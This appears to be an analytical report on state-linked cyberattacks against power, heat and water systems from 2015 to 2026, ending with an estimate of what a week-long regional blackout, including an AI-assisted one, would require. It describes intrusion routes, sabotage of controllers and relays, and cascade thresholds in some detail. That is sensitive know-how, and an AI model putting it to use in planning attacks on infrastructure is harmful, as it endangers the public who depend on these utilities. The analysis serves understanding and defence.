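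Center 16 is still looking for access. In July 2026, agencies from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand warned that it was scanning the internet for routers with default or weak passwords, and listed energy among the sectors at risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian State Hackers Target Vulnerable Routers Worldwide* describes how Center 16 copies the routers' settings, which can help an intruder get into the networks behind them.

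The Justice Department unsealed a second indictment on the same day, accusing an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute of helping to install malware called Triton in the safety system of a foreign refinery in 2017. The malware was meant to stop the safety system from working while the plant appeared normal. Instead it caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. In 2018 the same conspirators studied similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to hack the company that owned them. This group reached deeper into control equipment than Dragonfly is known to have done, although it did so at a refinery rather than a power or water utility.

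### China's accusations against the United States

China has responded to American accusations with its own. On 19 October 2025, its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long intrusion into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates and broadcasts China's standard time. According to the ministry, the NSA began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in the messaging service of a foreign phone brand to steal data from staff phones. The ministry said the agency then used stolen logins to enter the centre's computers in 2023, and later deployed 42 hacking tools against its networks.

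Power grids, telephone networks and banks all need accurate clocks. Grid operators use precise time to compare measurements from distant points, and some protective relays depend on it too. The ministry warned that an attack on the time service centre could interrupt the power supply. If so, one attack might affect many utilities at once, although a grid usually has more than one source of time and may run for a while without any.

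In April 2025 police in Harbin accused the NSA of attacking energy, transport, water and communications organisations in the surrounding province during the Asian Winter Games, and named three people they said were NSA agents. This accusation concerns utilities more directly than the one about the time centre.

Both cases are allegations. Chinese authorities have described tools and dates, but outside researchers have not been able to examine the affected computers. The accusations also came during a dispute in which each government wanted to present the other as the aggressor. They are not implausible, since American officials told journalists about similar operations in Iran and Russia. But an intrusion into a time centre could also be ordinary espionage, and China has not published evidence that the NSA prepared to stop the clocks.

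### Cases in India and elsewhere

The activity reported in India resembles Volt Typhoon's intrusions more closely. In February 2021 the security company Recorded Future reported that a group linked to China had targeted ten Indian power organisations during a military standoff between the two countries on their border. The targets included four of the five regional centres that balance supply and demand on India's grid. In April 2022 the company reported further likely intrusions at seven or more state-level control centres in northern India, near the disputed border in Ladakh.

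Recorded Future thought that the control centres had little value for economic espionage and that the hackers were probably gathering information about critical systems or preparing for later activity. Its technical evidence came from outside the victims' networks and consisted largely of internet traffic between Indian networks and servers it associated with the hackers. India's power minister said in 2022 that the attempts near Ladakh had failed. Some officials in Maharashtra suspected sabotage in a 2020 blackout in Mumbai, but the central government's power minister blamed human error, and Recorded Future did not establish a link between the hacking and the blackout.

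Groups that researchers link to Iran are also active. In February 2026 Dragos counted 26 groups worldwide that target industrial systems, 11 of them active in 2025. One of the newest, Pyroxene, overlaps with a hacking group that other researchers link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Pyroxene has expanded from the Middle East into North America and Western Europe through its targets' suppliers. Dragos itself doesn't attribute attacks to governments.

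### Equipment that a supplier can reach from abroad

A state may not need to break into a utility if a company under its authority supplies the equipment and keeps a connection to it. Solar inverters are the clearest example. They convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses, and they help control voltage. Many connect over the internet to the manufacturer's servers so the manufacturer can find faults and update the software. The same connection could carry an instruction to switch the inverter off or change how it responds to the grid.

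Going through an equipment supplier would skip several steps of an ordinary intrusion, because the supplier already has a way in, knows the equipment and may be able to reach thousands of units at once. A state would still need the supplier's cooperation or access to its servers, and there would have to be enough units in the right places to have a significant effect.

A transformer changes voltage using coils of metal around a steel core and needs no software to do so. The risk from a remote command lies mainly in the electronics around it, such as the controls for cooling and voltage adjustment. If these are not connected to an outside network, a foreign supplier would need another way to reach them.

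The public evidence of hidden access in such equipment is thin. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart Chinese-made inverters and batteries and found communication devices, including cellular radios, that the product documents did not list. Reuters cited two anonymous people familiar with the matter, who did not name the manufacturers or say how many units were affected. An undocumented radio would be a serious weakness because it could bypass the owner's firewall. It could also be a poorly documented maintenance feature or an unused part on a standard circuit board.

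Reuters also reported that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers. The incident is stronger evidence that remote shutdown is possible than that any government plans to use it.

Buying from a friendly country reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a utility still depends on its supplier's security. Russian hackers spread Havex through suppliers' updates, and there is no sign that the suppliers cooperated.

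### The American emergency order of August 2026

On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment in the bulk-power system, meaning power stations and the high-voltage network. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), lets the energy secretary prohibit a purchase, import or installation after finding that the equipment, or an important component or remote service, comes from a supplier under the control or jurisdiction of a "covered foreign entity". The secretary must also find that the deal poses an undue risk, such as sabotage or unauthorised access, or an unacceptable risk to national security. Covered entities include countries under American arms embargoes or sanctions, and the secretary can add others.

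The order names no country, but it is likely to affect mostly Chinese suppliers. Mondaq's *Trump Executive Order Targets Foreign-Sourced Bulk-power Equipment, Expands Department Of Energy Authority* (2026) points to China's dominance in large inverters, battery storage and industrial controls. Any ban must wait until the Energy Department makes its findings and writes rules, which are due by 24 December 2026.

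The secretary can also require utilities to isolate, disconnect or replace equipment they already own, after considering the effect on reliability and whether secure replacements are available. This is the most contested part of the order, which relies on an emergency law covering property in which a foreigner has an interest. National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026) questions whether that law extends to a transformer or inverter that an American utility owns outright. It also predicts that uncertainty about the rules will disrupt purchasing, financing and permits long before anyone enforces them.

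The prohibitions on new deals may be on firmer legal ground. The Supreme Court rejected the use of the same law for tariffs earlier in 2026, but blocking transactions and imports is closer to what the law expressly permits, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026). The main trade association for electrical manufacturers supports the order, although American manufacturers could gain from restrictions on foreign rivals. SAFE, an energy security group, also supports the order and asked for a targeted, risk-based process.

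The order states that foreign actors are increasingly creating and exploiting vulnerabilities in the power system, and that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors", but it cites no incident and no device found to have one. MeriTalk's *White House EO Aims to Ban ‘Foreign Adversary’-Made Grid Equipment* shows that Trump's May 2020 order on the same subject made almost the same statement about foreign actors. The 2020 order led to one ban, on certain Chinese equipment serving critical defence sites, which the Biden administration revoked in 2021 before letting the emergency lapse. The government may have secret evidence, but the public record contains only allegations of a backdoor in the American grid.

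A government can reasonably act before it finds a backdoor, because replacing equipment takes years and a well-hidden backdoor may be impossible to find. Besides sabotage, the order cites the risk that a trade disruption could cut off supplies, and it tells officials to favour American-made equipment in federal purchasing. Its costs and benefits therefore depend partly on industrial policy.

A narrower measure is to keep the equipment but cut the supplier's connection to it. Lithuania has passed a law that bars Chinese suppliers from remotely controlling its larger solar, wind and battery installations. Cutting the connection costs less than replacing the hardware, but the owner then has to find another safe way to install updates, and it would not stop a hidden radio from communicating.

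The American order excludes local distribution, so it would not cover equipment used only in a town network such as Littleton's. It also does not apply to water systems, and it would not have kept Volt Typhoon out of Littleton, where the intruders entered through a firewall.

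## Attacks that have disrupted power or water

Hackers have caused blackouts in Ukraine. In 2025 and 2026, hackers also stopped equipment at heat, power and water plants in Poland, the United States and probably Britain. Staff usually restored service within hours, and in several cases customers noticed nothing.

### Ukraine, 2015 to 2022

The attack on 23 December 2015 cut power to about 225,000 customers. The intruders took over operators' screens at three distribution companies and opened breakers at about 30 substations. They also tried to slow repairs by wiping computers, damaging the devices that link substations to control centres, and flooding a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. Crews closed the breakers by hand within hours, but some control centres were still not working normally two months later.

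A year later, on 17 December 2016, attackers opened breakers at a single high-voltage substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the capital's electricity use for roughly an hour. This time no one had to operate the controls by hand, because the malware, Industroyer, could send commands in the protocols that grid equipment uses. Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also meant to disable protective relays, so that restoring power by hand might damage equipment. That part of the attack failed because of programming mistakes.

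Researchers call the group behind both blackouts Sandworm. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over a series of attacks that included the blackouts.

Sandworm tried again to cut power in Ukraine during Russia's full-scale invasion. The Slovak security company ESET and Ukraine's government response team found a new version of Industroyer set to open breakers at high-voltage substations on the evening of 8 April 2022. The intruders had entered the network by February. Ukrainian officials said that defenders stopped the attack before anyone lost power, and that a successful attack would have cut off about two million people. That estimate assumes the malware would have worked at every site.

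The group did cause an outage on 10 October 2022, according to the security company Mandiant. It had access to a server that ran a substation's control software, possibly for up to three months. It used a function of that software to open the breakers, so it needed no special malware for the grid equipment. Two days later it wiped computers in the victim's office network. Mandiant thought the group might have developed the control-system part of the attack in as little as two months, much faster than in 2015. Mandiant did not name the utility or say how many people lost power.

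### The Saudi safety system

In 2017, intruders installed the Triton malware in the safety systems of a refinery in Saudi Arabia. The refinery did not supply electricity or water to the public, but similar safety systems protect some power stations. The intruders had reportedly been in the company's office network since 2014. The malware triggered two shutdowns, in June and August 2017, and engineers discovered it while investigating the second.

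The shutdowns interrupted production at the refinery, apparently without the attackers intending it, and exposed an operation they had worked on for years. No one was hurt. If the malware had worked as the prosecutors described, the plant would have kept running without its last automatic protection.

### Poland's wind farms and the large heat plant

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly 500,000 customers. CERT Polska concluded that one attacker was responsible for all of the attacks, and compared them to arson because they were purely destructive and came with no ransom demand.

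The farms connect to the grid through unstaffed substations. The attacker entered each substation through a firewall device whose remote-login page was open to the internet and required only a password. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen login may have given the attacker access to several farms. Many controllers and network devices inside the substations still had their default passwords.

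The attacker loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, making them restart repeatedly, and deleted the system files of others. In two cases the attacker also disabled protective relays. The destruction was at least partly automatic. It went through the devices within a substation in order of network address, and after one failure it did not go on to the next device.

Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska judged that the attacker had enough access to interrupt generation. It also judged that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

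The first signs of an intruder at the large heat plant date from between March and May 2025. The intruder looked through machines with "scada" in their names and in July copied the database that holds the network's passwords. Suspicious activity resumed late in the year. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same attacker was behind both periods of activity, although the interest in control systems suggests it.

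On the day of the attack, the intruder used the network's own management tools to spread a wiper, a program that destroys files. Security software had planted bait files that raise an alarm when altered, and it stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines where it was already running. A slightly changed version also failed later that day, and customers did not lose heating.

The attacker also used a file-wiping script, probably written by a language model, against a manufacturer with no link to the energy companies.

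Officials said the attacks came closer to causing a blackout than CERT Polska's findings support. A senior Polish minister said they had come "very close" to causing one for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. The UK government said that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska's figure of nearly half a million is for heat customers, and the damage it described at the plant was to data on computers. Losing those computers could have stopped the heat, depending on how long staff could run the plant without them.

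### The second Polish plant

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack on a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. At about 7:00 a.m. on 29 December, the attack shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water.

Maintenance work was under way, so the plant's managers assumed that a contractor's engineers had caused the failure by mistake, and they reported it only for information. CERT Polska knew of the other attacks that day and treated the failure as a possible intrusion. Its investigators took more than three months to reconstruct the intrusion.

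The attacker reached the heat plant through an otherwise unrelated wind farm. A cellular router at the wind farm's substation communicated with the local grid operator over a private mobile data network, separate from the public internet. From that router, the attacker could reach other customers' devices on the same network, including a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password and was connected to the plant's control network.

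The attacker began scanning the private network on 18 December, explored the plant's control network over the following week and connected to three controllers on 25 December. On 29 December, according to plant staff, the attacker put controllers into a stopped state and set passwords that locked the operators out. The operators reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups, starting at about 7:30, while the attacker was still in the network. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

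Resetting the controllers shortened the outage but erased their logs. The attacker wrecked the controller used to gain entry and reset the wind farm's router and firewall. Investigators recovered some of the evidence because the router's older software had kept its event log despite the reset.

Eleven days is a short time to prepare an attack on a plant's control equipment, but the attacker only had to stop the controllers, not make the turbine damage itself. Some of the preparation was also poor. Connections to several motor drives failed, probably because the attacker tried the wrong entry point.

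The faulty setting that let customers' devices reach one another was common in Poland, and CERT Polska believes it is widespread in other countries. Nine days before The Hacker News (2026) and others reported CERT Polska's findings, American agencies recommended private mobile networks as one way to isolate exposed equipment.

### Who attacked Poland

Britain and the EU's member states blame the FSB's Center 16 for the attack, while Dragos blames a group that overlaps with Sandworm. Much of the technical case against Center 16 comes from CERT Polska, which matched the hacked servers and routers used in the attack to those used by Dragonfly. Holyrood reports that Dragonfly is one of the British government's names for Center 16.

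The wiper is weak evidence that Sandworm was responsible. CERT Polska found that its general design resembled the group's earlier tools, but not closely enough to establish a link, and could not determine whether Sandworm took part. Some news reports still name Sandworm, including Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN*, which was published after the governments' announcement. Control of hacked routers can pass from one group to another and wipers are easy to imitate, so neither is decisive evidence. The governments may also have secret intelligence. Both suspected groups work for the Russian state, so the dispute is over which agency was responsible.

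CERT Polska did not say who attacked the second plant. In EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, a July 2026 statement, the EU accused Center 16 of sabotaging Polish "combined heating and power plants", and the plural suggests it meant both. The route through a wind farm and the similar treatment of network devices also link the second plant to the same operation.

In April 2026 Sweden blamed a pro-Russian group with links to Russian security and intelligence services for a 2025 attack on a heating plant, WSLS (2026) reported.

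### Minnesota's water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers interfered with equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The state's technology agency counted a system as "impacted" if investigators confirmed malicious activity in its equipment, so the total can include systems that never lost water. WTOP News' *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026) reported that most of the confirmed attacks involved equipment used to monitor and control water systems remotely.

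Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, had the clearest interruption. The attackers shut down the controls for its well and treatment plant, leaving only the water in its tower, and the city asked residents to use less for a few hours. City workers took about 90 minutes to disconnect the affected system, load a backup and restart the plant, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. The tower usually holds about two days' supply, so no one ran out.

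Plymouth, with about 80,000 residents, lost its cellular links to two water towers and several sewage pumping stations. Crews ran the sites by hand until the links came back on Tuesday afternoon. South St. Paul also switched to manual operation. Maple Plain kept its water running but declared a local emergency to support its response, The Hacker News reported.

The state called the attacks coordinated because they shared the same timing, method of access and type of equipment affected. It did not conclude that one group was responsible for all of them.

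### The attacks in other states

Minnesota was one of several states attacked. On 30 July the FBI and EPA warned in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks since 27 July. The attackers had found controllers connected directly to the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses, so operators could not see or control the equipment. Some utilities had flooding, and some lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA said the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

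Estimates of the total differ. CISA later said attackers had hit more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, listed 55 attacks in nine states, including 36 in Minnesota and nine in Michigan. CSIS relied on public coverage, so its list would have missed attacks that were not publicly reported.

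Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the list and describes an attack in Georgia as the most damaging. The attackers locked out operators and shut down a pump station, and water pressure fell. CSIS rated that attack medium in severity and all the others lower.

Small Wars Journal suggests that the attackers concentrated on Minnesota because of its role in the 2026 elections. A more ordinary explanation is that many towns there shared a supplier. The FBI and EPA noted that contractors had set up similar networks for several victims, which would let an attacker use the same method on each of a contractor's customers. Minnesota may also have searched harder for attacks than other states, or published more of what it found.

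### Who attacked the water systems

The evidence points to Iran, but the American government had not publicly blamed it for the Minnesota attacks by 12 August, when OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) appeared. President Trump had dismissed the idea that Iran was responsible on 31 July and blamed Minnesota's officials instead, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. American intelligence agencies privately blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). Investigators also considered whether someone else had posed as Iran to escalate the war.

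CyberAv3ngers, a group that researchers link to the Revolutionary Guards, claimed responsibility. The claim alone is weak evidence, since Iranian groups often exaggerate their attacks to spread fear, as Nikita Shah explains in CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*. The choice of target is stronger evidence, because Iranian hackers tried to raise chlorine levels in Israel's water in 2020 and attacked American water systems in 2023, and CyberAv3ngers has repeatedly targeted controllers.

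On 18 November the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told a House committee in writing that Iranian state groups and pro-Iranian criminals had targeted American infrastructure since the war began early in 2026. *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Report, 2026) quotes him as describing Iran's past attacks as "localized", with minimal damage to poorly protected sites. His statement is the clearest official account of Iran's operations during the war, but it covers five sectors and does not establish who attacked Minnesota.

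CyberAv3ngers looked more capable after 30 November, when Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that the group had spent 18 months building tools for controllers from several makers. In 2023 the group put slogans on operators' screens, and it now rewrites control programs and falsifies readings, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). The victims' controllers were reachable from the internet. Unit 42 also found that the group had tampered with safety logic and weakened alarms at American water and British energy sites, according to YAC News' *Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (2026).

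Tampering with alarms could be more dangerous than the July lockouts. When a screen stops working, operators notice immediately or within hours and can go to the pump. If the screen shows normal readings and no alarm sounds, they may not know they need to go. At least one utility found altered control programs in July, after staff noticed differences between several sites.

Shah argues that the water attacks were opportunistic, used basic methods and were meant to frighten the public rather than escalate the war. The weak passwords and exposed controllers fit this. Unit 42's later findings weaken part of the argument, because a group that spends 18 months on its tools is planning ahead even if it picks easy victims. Shah also notes that Iranian hackers had held some access since January 2025. The attacks may therefore have combined long preparation with a quick choice of targets. They could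 reflect either restraint or the limit of what Iran can do. Geller (2026) reported on 4 December in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* that researchers now consider the group a larger concern.

### The British generator

A British power plant was offline for four days in July 2026, around the time of the Minnesota attacks. The Telegraph first reported the outage, citing unnamed sources who suspected Iranian hackers. Michael Shanks, an energy minister, confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name it, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. The outage had no noticeable effect on Britain's electricity supply.

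The plant was down for four days, far longer than in most of the other outages, and officials have not explained why. A small company might have had to wait for a specialist or a replacement part, or might have kept the plant off until it was sure the intruders were gone. Unit 42 found that CyberAv3ngers targeted British energy sites, which makes Iranian involvement more plausible but does not tie the group to this plant.

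### The power cut in Caracas

On 3 January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a night raid on Caracas while parts of the city had no power. President Trump said that American expertise had turned off the lights. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped clear a path for the raid's aircraft, but did not say that they had attacked the grid.

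The New York Times later reported, citing unnamed officials, that a cyberattack had caused the blackout. The blackout lasted minutes in most of the city, but some districts near the base where Maduro was captured had no power for up to 36 hours. American aircraft were bombing military sites around Caracas that night, so physical damage could explain the longer outages. This report grades the cyberattack on the Caracas grid as reported rather than admitted, although the president hinted at it broadly.

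### The cases compared

The table gives the time the attackers had access before they acted, where investigators have published it.

| Case | Access before the attack | Sites and people affected | Length of outage | Why it ended or failed | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 19 months | Three companies, about 30 substations, 225,000 customers | 3 to 6 hours | Crews closed breakers by hand | GRU officers indicted |
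| Ukraine, December 2016 | Months | One substation, a fifth of Kyiv's electricity use | About 1 hour | Staff restored power by hand; the attack on relays failed | GRU officers indicted |
| Saudi refinery, 2017 | Reportedly about 3 years | One plant | Two shutdowns | The malware tripped the safety system | Employee of a Russian defence institute indicted |
| Ukraine, April 2022 | At least about 6 weeks | High-voltage substations; officials feared for 2 million people | None, according to officials | Defenders found the malware in time | Sandworm, technically documented |
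| Ukraine, October 2022 | Up to 3 months | One utility; number of people unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Sandworm, technically documented |
| Poland, farms and large heat plant, December 2025 | About 9 months at the heat plant | At least 30 farms and a plant with nearly 500,000 heat customers | None | Farms kept generating; security software stopped the wiper | Britain and EU states blame Center 16; Dragos disagrees |
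| Poland, second heat plant, December 2025 | 11 days | One plant, 50,000 residents | Brief for the plant, none for customers | Staff reloaded backups | No culprit named by CERT Polska; the EU appears to blame Center 16 |
| American water systems, July 2026 | Unknown | More than 100 systems, over 30 in Minnesota | About 90 minutes at Braham; others varied | Manual operation, backups and stored water | Iran, reported |
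| British generator, July 2026 | Unknown | One small plant | 4 days | Unpublished | Iran, reported |
| Caracas, January 2026 | Unknown | Parts of the city | Minutes, up to 36 hours in places | Unpublished | United States, reported |

Attackers now reach dozens of small sites at once, but they have had little effect at most of them. In Poland and the United States they got in through default passwords and equipment exposed to the internet, which anyone can search for across a whole country. Attackers caused the worst confirmed blackout, in Ukraine in 2015, through deep access to only three companies. No attack has yet combined the number of sites reached in Minnesota with the control over breakers that attackers had in Ukraine.

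Most of the outages were short because the physical equipment survived. A pump or breaker still works when its controller is locked, so staff can run it by hand or reload the controller's program. The FBI and EPA found that how badly the July attacks affected a utility depended partly on its ability to switch to manual control. Recovery required people who knew the plant and were close enough to reach it, and Braham also had water in its tower.

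The record is incomplete. The attack on the second Polish plant would have been recorded as a contractor's mistake if CERT Polska had not already been investigating that day's other attacks, and other utilities have probably misread attacks in the same way. Governments and companies also keep some cases secret. Long, widespread blackouts are much harder to hide or misread, so the missing cases are more likely to be small.

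### Code compared with bombs, drones and gunfire

Physical attacks have damaged power grids far more than hacking has. On the day of Sandworm's attack in October 2022, Russia launched its first mass missile and drone strikes on Ukraine's energy system. About a week later, President Zelensky said that Russia had destroyed 30 percent of the country's power stations. After a barrage on 23 November 2022, all of Ukraine's nuclear power stations disconnected from the grid and most of the country lost power for a time. Between March and May 2024, Ukraine lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity to Russian strikes, roughly half of what it needs on a cold winter day.

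Even a small physical attack can cause a longer outage than the blackouts in Ukraine that investigators have traced to hackers. In December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some of them for four days. Gunfire and missiles break transformers and other heavy equipment, which crews have to repair or replace, while most hackers have left that equipment intact.

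The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Russia has fired thousands of missiles and drones at Ukraine's energy system but has tried to black it out with malware only a few times. A government at war can also bomb a substation more quickly than it can learn to control one. Hacking is more useful against countries that a government does not want to bomb or cannot bomb. Russia has not fired missiles at Polish heat plants, and Iran could reach a pump in Minnesota by hacking but not with missiles.

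## What a long, widespread shutdown would require

No hacker has yet caused a blackout that covered a large region and lasted for days. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines the extreme case of an AI-assisted attack on the American grid that does $100 billion of economic damage. GovAI estimates that the attacker would have to cut power to around 100 million people, just under a third of the population, for roughly a week. By its estimate, that would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far.

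Multiplying the number of people affected by the days without power gives a rough comparison of outages. A week without power for 100 million people is 700 million person-days. In the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, 225,000 customers lost power for at most six hours, or about 56,000 customer-days. Counting each customer as one person, the week-long shutdown would be roughly 12,000 times larger. But a customer is a household or business and may stand for several people. At two and a half people per customer, the ratio falls to about 5,000, and if the average outage in Ukraine was also closer to three hours, it rises to about 10,000.

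This gap is based on what attackers have done, and few have tried to do more. GovAI accepts that the most capable states may already be able to carry out the $100 billion attack. It analyses two methods. An attacker could physically damage important equipment, so that power can't fully return until crews repair or replace it, or could start a cascading failure and then keep the grid from recovering.

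### Starting a cascade

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, though not an attack, is the best recent example of how fast a grid can fail. The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. In that time Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, which was all the power their customers were using.

A blackout can spread quickly because the grid's own protective relays make most of the disconnections. In the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the 355 MW of generation lost around Granada was only about 1 percent of the load that the two countries eventually lost.

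On most days a grid would absorb a loss of that size, but Spain's was already having trouble controlling its voltage. An attacker can't count on finding a grid in that state, and would otherwise have to disconnect enough at once to make a healthy grid fail. *Business Blackout* (2015), a scenario produced by the London insurance market Lloyd's with the University of Cambridge, estimates that this would take the sudden loss of at least 10 percent of a region's generating capacity when demand is at its peak. For the north-eastern United States, that meant more than 18,000 MW, or about 50 large generators. Knake mentions another scenario in which losing nine transformers would cause widespread outages, so there is no agreed minimum.

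### Restarting from zero

After the Iberian blackout, Portugal needed 12 hours to restore power and Spain 16, according to Digital Substation. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, puts the last reconnections at around 17 hours. The restart took more than 600 times as long as the collapse, even though the power stations and lines were largely undamaged.

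Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. Engineers begin with the few that can start without outside power, such as some hydroelectric dams, or with a line from a neighbour whose grid is still running, as Spain did with lines from France and Morocco. They energise one stretch of the network at a time and reconnect customers in blocks. If a block is too big for the generators already running, frequency drops and the relays disconnect everything again. Engineers also have to match the frequencies of separately running areas before joining them.

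A week is about ten times as long as the Iberian restoration took. To keep the power off that long, an attacker who has only started a cascade would have to make the restart fail repeatedly, using access that the defenders are now searching for. Each failure gives the defenders more evidence, and they can disconnect the control network from outside networks and send staff to work the equipment by hand.

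*Integrated Infrastructure* (Kelly, Leverett and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical campaign of this kind against the south-east of England. In the scenario, a hostile state recruits a disgruntled contractor, who spends six months hiding rogue devices in at least 65 substations. The state then switches off groups of substations in turn. Engineers restart each one within hours, but it fails again, and they don't realise the failures are part of one attack until someone finds the first device. Staff then have to search the substations one by one. The rolling blackouts last three weeks in the mildest version and twelve in the worst, although customers have power for about half of that time.

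In this scenario, attackers could cause a long disruption without destroying heavy equipment, but they would need an insider with physical access and engineers who are slow to suspect an attack. Researchers published the scenario weeks after the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, and utilities would probably suspect an attack sooner today. Attackers have also tried to obstruct recovery with code alone. Johansmeyer (2025) notes in *Lights Out*, a sceptical article about hacking and blackouts, that the malware found in Ukraine in April 2022 included parts meant to hinder restoration. Defenders stopped that attack, so no one knows how much those parts would have prolonged an outage.

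Defenders' caution could prolong a blackout without any further action by the attacker. In the Lloyd's scenario, companies keep undamaged generators switched off because they don't know what wrecked the others, and parts of New York go without power for up to two weeks. Waiting would be reasonable, because connecting a healthy generator to a grid that may still contain an intruder could put it out of service for months.

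### Breaking equipment, and repairing it

Damaged equipment can't be restarted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, notes that burnt-out transformers can take years to replace. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, and each can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Utilities keep and share some spares, which helps when a storm or explosion destroys a few transformers but would not cover the loss of dozens.

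Causing that damage by remote command is difficult. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, researchers showed that commands sent over a network could badly damage a generator, but only if its protective devices had failed or the attacker had compromised them too. When the devices worked, the generator disconnected and survived. In the Lloyd's scenario, attackers get into more than 100 sites, but protective relays stop them at 57 percent of the control rooms. The researchers also thought that utilities could eventually repair most of the generators damaged this way.

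The attackers in the scenario damage 50 of the region's 676 large generators, which take an average of three and a half months to return to service. About half of the affected area still has power again within three days, because the other generators can carry much of the load. The rest has rolling blackouts, which last for weeks in some places. Blacking out a region for a week this way would therefore require destroying much more than it takes to start the cascade, or breaking equipment that the rest of the grid can't work around.

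A long outage is easier to cause by physical attack than by cyberattack. A single arson attack in Berlin cut power to 45,000 households for five days in January 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Rising Attacks on Power Grids Push Utilities to Prepare*. That is 225,000 household-days without power, four times the figure for the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine.

Hurricanes are a better comparison for the repair work. Hurricane Ida left more than a million households in Louisiana without power in 2021, many of them for over a week, in the late-summer heat. Johansmeyer argues that an outage caused by hackers would probably be shorter, because staff can undo most damage to software and settings faster than they can rebuild fallen lines. The record so far supports this. But a million households without power for a week is about 18 million person-days, so GovAI's case is equivalent to about 40 Idas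 at once.

After a hurricane, unaffected regions send workers and equipment to help restore power. If 100 million people had lost power, far fewer regions would have workers to spare, and those that did might keep them at home in case they were next. Recovering from an attack on control systems would also require engineers who understand both the equipment and the intrusion, and there are far fewer of them than line workers. Kelly and colleagues made the supply of these engineers one of the main differences between the mild and severe versions of their scenario.

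Knake warns that some newer American systems may also have no manual controls to fall back on. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* points out that CISA, which coordinates the federal response, has no clear power to direct other agencies in a crisis.

### Coordinating the attack

GovAI found no single technical skill, on either route, that determines whether the $100 billion attack is possible. In its analysis, a lack of operational capacity to apply many different skills to dozens to hundreds of targets limits attackers. AI agents might ease that limit because they could do much of the work in parallel.

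The grid's size and variety make coordination difficult. The continental United States has more than 7,000 power plants on three largely separate grids, according to CSIS, and Knake counts 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations. A blackout on one grid does not normally spread to the others. The Lloyd's researchers noted that a weakness is usually specific to a particular make of generator, control program and plant layout, so a method that works at one plant may fail at the next. An attacker has to adapt the method to each plant or settle for the fraction of plants where it works.

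The strikes also have to come close together. If generators failed over several days, operators would notice after the second or third and take the rest safely offline to check them. Until the strikes, every foothold has to stay hidden, and each additional site adds to the risk of discovery. Suppose the operators at each of 100 sites have a 1 percent chance of noticing the intruder and warning the others. The chance of staying hidden at every site is then 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 percent. Real sites are not independent, but the risk grows with their number in much the same way.

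Lloyd's estimated in 2015 that the attack would take a sizeable team, many months and several million dollars. That estimate looks low beside Nitro Zeus, the American plan to disable Iran's grid and air defences, which reportedly involved thousands of people and cost tens of millions of dollars. Nitro Zeus covered much more than electricity, but a government preparing such an operation evidently needed a lot of people.

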